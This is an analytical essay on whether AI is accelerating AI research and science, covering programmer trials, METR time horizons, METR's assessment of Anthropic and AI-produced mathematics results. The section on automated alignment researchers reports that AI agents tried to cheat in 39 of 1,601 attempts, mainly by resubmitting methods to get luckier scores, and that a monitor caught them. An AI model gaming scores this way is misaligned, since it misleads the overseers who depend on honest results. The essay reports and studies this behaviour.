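The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He illustrates this with Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their figures of 9 and 15 per cent suggest that less than a doubling would be enough.

Counting computing power as part of research effort can explain a gap as large as Naam's. The fourfold gain applies to engineers' work, but about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending went on computing. If labour has a third of the weight, making it four times as productive raises total research effort about 1.6-fold. This is a gain of 3 per cent per point on the index, about a fifth of the gain required for the loop. If engineers are actually only twice as productive, the gain is about a tenth of that required. Naam's figure is quite plausible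 for the loop as it runs today.

His argument is also meant to cover fully automated research, where the evidence for such a large gap is weaker. The table shows the strength of the loop after full automation, calculated from the estimates of *r*. Progress accelerates only if this strength is above 1.

| Basis for the estimate | If labour can replace compute | If compute has two-thirds of the weight |
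|---|---|---|
| Published papers, highest of three fields | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| Published papers, lowest of three fields | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| The same, with efficiency growing only 1.5-fold a year | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Only the value of 0.12 implies a gap of the size Naam describes. That value holds only if compute has most of the weight and software improves only as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found for small models. The other values in the right-hand column imply that the loop would have to be about 1.6 to 3 times stronger to reach the threshold. If labour can replace compute, the estimates based on papers are above the threshold.

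Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find and that each advance takes more resources. Both are true, but *r* already includes them, since it compares progress with the growing effort behind it, so counting them against the loop again would be double-counting. His doubts about large groups of AI agents, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), are a separate objection, because Jones's equation has no firm limit on parallel work.

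Naam also argued in September 2026 that AI progress showed no sign of a runaway acceleration. Two months later, METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic had made two years' progress in one year and that AI assistance explained most of the speed-up (reported in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A doubling is compatible with Naam's view, since a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress faster.

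In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI had measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google had. This is a good reason to expect full automation later than the benchmark suggests, but it has no direct bearing on *r*, which determines whether research would accelerate once AI could do all of it.

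## Controlled tests of AI on research work

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly decide, for each task, whether a person may use AI, so a consistent difference in average time must come from AI. Company records, such as those behind the estimates of *r*, cannot be used to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the same years.

### Two trials with programmers

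Early experiments mostly reported gains, but on artificial exercises such as writing a very simple web server. Studies of real work counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase just by writing longer code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial run at METR, avoided both problems. The researchers asked 16 experienced programmers to list jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a programmer described a job, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. The 246 jobs took about two hours each.

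The jobs took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

The slowdown is now out of date, since it concerns the AI of early 2025 and people who already knew their projects extremely well. The participants' misjudgement of their own speed matters more today, because many later claims of large gains from AI, including the fourfold figure from Anthropic's engineers, also come from people judging their own speed.

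METR (2026) ran a second trial starting in August 2025, with newer AI, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The last column of the table shows the times converted into uplift.

| Programmers | Time taken with AI | Range | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, ten of the same people | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new people | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

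Both later ranges are consistent with AI having no effect. METR still thinks that AI had probably begun to speed programmers up, and by more than these figures, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that gained most. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put people off too. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers told METR that they were holding some tasks back from the trial. One admitted avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

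A trial can miss most of AI's effect if programmers hold back the jobs that AI speeds up most. Suppose every job takes ten hours without AI, and AI cuts half of the jobs to nine hours and the other half to two. The average saving is 45 per cent, but a programmer who holds back the second half will show a saving of only 10 per cent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) gives some support to METR's suspicion, using the same data. The speed-up was 6 per cent overall but 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If they held back mainly such tasks, the trial underestimated the gain, though 12 per cent is still small.

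Timing the work also became harder, because a programmer running several AI agents at once can't easily tell how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as now unreliable. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that nobody could hold any back, but those tasks would be artificial, like the ones in the early experiments.

### Time horizons

Testing AI by itself avoids these problems, since nobody has to work without it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results:

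chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time the expert needs, *k* measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the system has a 50 per cent chance of success. If *h* is 27 hours and *k* is 1, the system completes 96 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of tasks that take just under seven hours, and half of those that take 27. These are the hours a human expert would need, and the system may finish much sooner.

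Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed new tasks because models could do nearly all of the old ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, a few lucky successes can change the result a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March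 she thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to her original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If METR had overestimated every human time twofold, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. The growth rate could still be biased if METR timed better programmers on the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be faster than measured.

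Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same coding and optimisation tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but are still weaker at them. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

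### AI systems as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems carry out whole cycles of alignment research, from reading the literature to testing an idea. Alignment means getting AI to behave as people intend. The researchers chose ten common failures, such as flattering users, lying under pressure and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each attempt used one chip for about half an hour, and a run lasted up to two days.

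The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40 to 70 per cent on a test has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had three to five tests for each failure and had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one test and none on another therefore scored zero, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of a single test. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

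For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost $128, about a tenth of what one researcher costs for eight hours, excluding the chips used for training.

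Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also had far more attempts, with about 150 scored methods per failure compared with about four human ideas. If all the ideas had come from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four only 1.0, so the agents could have done better just by making more attempts. But when Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, the agents did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction, so the human ideas don't seem to have been better starting points.

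Another test came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

All of this depended on quick, cheap feedback. Five agents working in parallel can make 150 half-hour attempts in 15 hours. If each attempt took two days, they would need two months. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time. The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. A monitor caught these cases, and none affected the reported methods, but cheating is easier to catch when there are fixed rules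 and a score to check.

### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test in physics, giving five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right for a total of $116, or $2.33 per problem. A leading expert in the right specialty would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and other physicists considerably longer. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions. Without internet access, it got 46 right. Two agents running models with downloadable weights got 27 and 21 right with internet access.

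In one problem, the agent had to adapt a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues call such work "turn-the-crank" research because it applies known methods to a new case. The results are new and sometimes publishable, but none is a breakthrough.

The agents also had to give only a final number, which doesn't show whether their reasoning was sound. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the strongest models scored above 95 per cent on 75 problems in quantum field theory, but that models sometimes reached a correct answer by reasoning that did not support it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, marked each part of a solution and found lower scores. They asked five models to derive published results and then to work out what would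 follow if the theoretical assumptions were different. The models solved 49 to 68 per cent of the first kind of problem and, without outside help, 19 to 74 per cent of the second. The stricter marking may explain part of the difference from Astra's 98 per cent, but the models and problems also differed.

Before physicists can calculate anything, they have to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something calculable. Chandra and colleagues find current agents much weaker at these earlier steps than at calculation. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, which agents rarely manage to do. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit that these are impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences. But they point out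 that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they had solved important open problems in mathematics.

### Why checkable work improves faster

AI does best in these tests when a computer can check the answer, partly because reinforcement learning works best when success can be checked automatically. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities were mostly about programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

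Checking also makes an unreliable system useful. Suppose an AI system succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent. After seven attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99 per cent, and a program can find a successful one by checking them all. If the answers are hard to check, somebody has to read and judge all seven, and may well choose a wrong one.

AI might eventually overcome this limit. METR found progress on hard-to-score tasks too, and a model could learn judgement from records of which research ideas later succeeded. But those records build up slowly in any field where it takes years to find out whether an idea was good.

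### From test scores to the speed of a field

At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow a thousandfold in three years, but this does not mean that research speeds up a thousandfold. The longest horizon rose about 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI had roughly doubled the company's progress.

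One reason for the difference is that horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not how much work gets done. When the horizon rises from one hour to two, AI can take on some new tasks, but the time saved depends on how common those tasks are and how long people spend checking the results. The test tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. Naam argues that mechanically graded tests favour clear-cut problems and leave out the messiness of real jobs. The ratios he gives for September 2026 imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes for Google's, at an 80 per cent success rate.

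By Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If calculations like those in TheoPhysEval take up two of the six months a physicist spends on a paper, doing them instantly still leaves four months of work and makes her only 1.5 times as fast. Making each calculation cheaper, say three cents instead of three dollars, doesn't change that.

She could also run hundreds of calculations she would never have attempted by hand, which might change physics much more than saving two months on a paper. But she would then have to decide which results deserved attention, and on present evidence AI would be of limited help with that.

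## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies use AI in their research more heavily than most scientists do, and they keep records of how good each new model is. If better AI already speeds up AI progress, the effect should appear at these companies first.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that is the most direct observation so far of such a feedback loop. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but it learned when each one became available to most employees. Outsiders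 see only the release dates, and a model can help with research before it is released or even if it never is.

### A doubled pace

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
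| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 per cent interval allows only for errors in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how hard the test tasks are. If many tasks are almost equally hard, a small gain in ability lets a model solve a lot of them at once. An analyst who assumed that the difficulty was spread evenly would interpret the same scores as a large gain in ability. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out an acceleration of only 10 per cent.

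METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, in which case the acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. METR also based its own judgement on evidence other than the index, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

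The estimated acceleration also depends on the starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes estimates that Anthropic made in spring 2026. If the change began with the model Opus 4.5, the index's yearly rise had increased from 15.5 points to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.28. So few models had come out since then that a single very good model, Mythos Preview, could account for most of the difference.

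Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Someone could still argue this from the public models alone. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR itself concluded, more cautiously, that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump.

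### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of it. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

That guess is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributes, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and it applies the 80 per cent figure only to the acceleration as of October 2026. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, so part of the increase may be a recovery.

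The index has sped up before, when AI did little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the best scores to April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step and with greater use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore have about as large an effect as the one METR found in 2026. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on each stage of training, so it was better placed than outsiders to notice another such method, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

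*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early stop, but it doesn't show what would happen at ten or a hundred times the old pace. People were still doing essential work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this could change soon.

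### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speedup at perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her estimate has three steps.

Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on both its training compute and its software. Suppose each used to contribute half of the yearly progress. For progress to double while compute's contribution stays the same, software's contribution must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old yearly total. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast as before. She widens this to between 2 and 3 times, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

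Earlier figures support this step. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. If Anthropic's index has the same scale, the old rate of 15.5 points a year is equivalent to 3.4 doublings a year. Software efficiency was roughly tripling each year, which accounts for 1.6 of those doublings, slightly under half.

Next, Cotra accounts for experiments by assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the square-root formula. Software progress then rises only as the square root of labour, so labour has to rise 4- to 9-fold for progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast.

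How much labour has to rise depends heavily on the formula. If labour can replace compute as easily as in Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic estimate, a 3- to 6-fold rise is enough. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, labour has to rise 8- to 27-fold. If the two are such poor substitutes that unlimited labour could only double software progress, AI could not have sped up research enough to double overall progress. So if METR is right about both the pace and the cause, its result is evidence against the most pessimistic view of compute bottlenecks.

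Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold for this reason and calls it very uncertain.

The adjustment could easily be larger. The table is based on the assumptions that software used to provide half of all progress, that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, and that the square-root formula holds. It also uses the same yearly tripling of software efficiency and an *r* of 1.

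| Overall pace | Uplift needed at first | Uplift needed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 times | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 1.9 times | 6 | 29 |
| 2.8 times | 15 | about 360 |

In the third row, software improves 2.4 times as fast, so six months brings nearly 15 months of progress at the old rate. The next ideas are then about 2.2 times as hard to find. To make up for this, labour has to increase by the square of 2.2, or nearly fivefold, which multiplies the original sixfold increase to give 29. If *r* is 1.4 instead of 1, the 29 falls to 18.

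A tenfold uplift is possible on these assumptions, but METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 allows anything from almost no uplift to an implausibly large one. A several-hundredfold uplift is hard to believe when people still direct most of the work. Either the pace has not risen that much, or AI is not the main cause, or the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly than the table assumes.

Estimates also differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about five times, and puts the figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around eight. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, which would mean about fortyfold if its staff were right in reporting a fourfold gain.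 The Redwood post describes that as far too high.

### What a twelvefold gain would mean

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October, their average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

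METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and added that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. An error that large could make a threefold or fourfold gain feel much larger, though it could not lead people to report a twelvefold speedup when AI had actually slowed them down.

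A researcher who did all her work 12 times as fast would finish a 40-hour week's work in three hours and 20 minutes. If meetings, reading and thinking about results still took ten hours, she could work at most four times as fast overall. A twelvefold gain on the tasks that people give to AI is much easier to believe than a twelvefold gain on all of a researcher's work.

Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" in a stricter sense, which the polls did not cover. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The skipped experiments were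 probably less promising than the ones they ran, so ten times as many experiments would not produce ten times as many useful results.

The closeness of 10 and 12 therefore only weakly supports Cotra's estimate. I expect the true uplift to be lower than the polls suggest, but public evidence can't establish how much lower.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision. This share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes Anthropic's model Claude as leading this work.

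If people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, the company would do only about 1.35 times as much work as before. Most of any larger uplift must come from AI helping with work that people still lead. The March figure also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, because the acceleration began when Claude was leading almost none of the research.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A few months of data are weak evidence for this forecast, and the last tasks may well be the hardest to automate.

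The hours worked by AI agents have risen even faster than the share of work that AI leads. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, but human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff had begun building tools to keep track of the agents.

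OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar figures. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher's agents used over $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and each user in the top tenth used more than $7,000.

An hour of agent time is not worth a fixed amount of human time, because an agent may do a day's programming in an hour or waste the hour on a mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. If an agent's hour were worth exactly as much as a person's, which is an arbitrary assumption, OpenAI would have about four times its former labour. By the square-root formula, its software would then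 improve twice as fast, which is believable.

OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. Over the six months to July, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By November, agents were finishing 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. Kahn (2026) stresses in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

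Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so AI may not be the only cause. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and computing power may become a tighter limit.

One episode suggests that chips were already scarce. In August, security restrictions cut the computing used for reinforcement learning on OpenAI's Astra model by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, so extra chips would have helped them more than extra ideas.

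### Redactions, benchmarks and a share sale

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The estimates would directly test the first step of Cotra's argument. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible for a company with close competitors, but without the evidence outsiders cannot check METR's guess about AI's share.

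METR disclosed where redactions affected its conclusions, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how the company divided computing power between safety and capabilities, and that one member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticised redactions.

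Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors might pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own research. But METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. And METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In that report, Anthropic put the effect of AI at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

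The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Meeting it requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra believes it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

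The benchmarks are a more serious problem than the share sale. They mostly consist of well-specified tasks, and AI may have improved much less at messier work. Anthropic's models also now get close to full marks on more of the tests, which leaves fewer hard tasks to distinguish the newest models. Even a perfectly measured doubling on this index could mean a smaller change in how useful AI is to a biologist, or to an AI researcher choosing what to work on.

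### One doubling out of ten

Science would have to double its pace about ten times to become a thousand times faster. METR found roughly one doubling, in AI research at a single company. The first two steps of Cotra's argument imply that making AI progress a thousand times faster, with compute still growing at its old rate, would require about four million times as much research labour, even if ideas did not get harder to find. Progress that fast would need a different way of doing research that depends far less on large experiments.

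The first doubling matters much more if it leads to others. Suppose the pace doubles after every stretch of what used to be two years of progress. Anthropic completed the first stretch in the past year. The next would take six months at four times the old pace, and the one after that would take three months. The pace would reach a thousand times the old one within a year from now. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

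If the speed-up in late 2025 was a one-time change, the next ten years will bring roughly twenty years of AI progress at the old rate. METR's comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 cannot show whether the pace is still rising. Determining that would require data from more new models.

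## What AI has changed in mathematics and the natural sciences

AI progress could double at one company without speeding up any other science. Mathematics is likely to speed up early because it needs almost no experiments and a computer can check a proof. If the speed-up there were brief, that would suggest that discoveries are getting harder to make.

### Results on 372 problems

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, traces the recent run of results to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In August, OpenAI released ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. The computing cost about $2,000 in total, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes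 problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and carries a million-dollar prize.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), found that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. They thought at least three of the results were worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

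The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for work at this level.

Many of the proofs came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Published figures for the share range from 42 to about 45 per cent, probably of the problems rather than the manuscripts. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 checked manuscripts, which is 22 per cent of the 722 manuscripts but 44 per cent of the 372 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the other results "could have issues".

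OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000. If a mathematician who costs $125,000 a year would need two years for such a problem, the model was 23 to 230 times cheaper, but only on the roughly one in ten problems where it made any progress.

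It is much harder to say how many years of ordinary progress the results represent. One of the papers in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation on square tables of numbers. For tables with *n* rows, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^*ω*. Mathematicians lowered the known upper limit on *ω* from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.376 in 1990, but only to 2.371 by 2024. The paper gives a limit of 2.25, an improvement that would take about a thousand years at the pace of 1990 to 2024 but six years at the pace of 1969 to 1990.

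The practical gain is smaller than one might expect from either number. For a table with 10,000 rows, lowering *ω* from 2.371 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps to about a third, but methods of this kind usually have so much overhead that nobody uses them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

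Volunteers took about a day to verify the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics, rather than an easier statement that looks similar. Several proof checkers then checked every step. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

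Alpöge did part of the work himself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he says he saw how to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and found the right setting for the full one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. If that result helped him, one company's AI discovery contributed to another's within six weeks.

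The problem stood open for 167 years, about 1,500 times as long as those 41 days, but this ratio does not show a thousandfold acceleration. The proof relies on theories that mathematicians developed during the 167 years, and AI did not have to redo that work. The comparison also covers only a spectacular success and leaves out the problems on which AI has failed.

A better measure of AI's contribution is how much later the proof would have come without it, which could be decades or months. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently guessed that even an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050. But Alessandro Maria Masullo had for months been showing other mathematicians a 900-page draft of a different proof, written without AI. If Masullo's proof works, AI brought the theorem forward by very little. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems.

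The cost is unknown too. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

Earlier in November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The conjecture, from 2009, implies that on most random inputs a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the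 proof and understood it.

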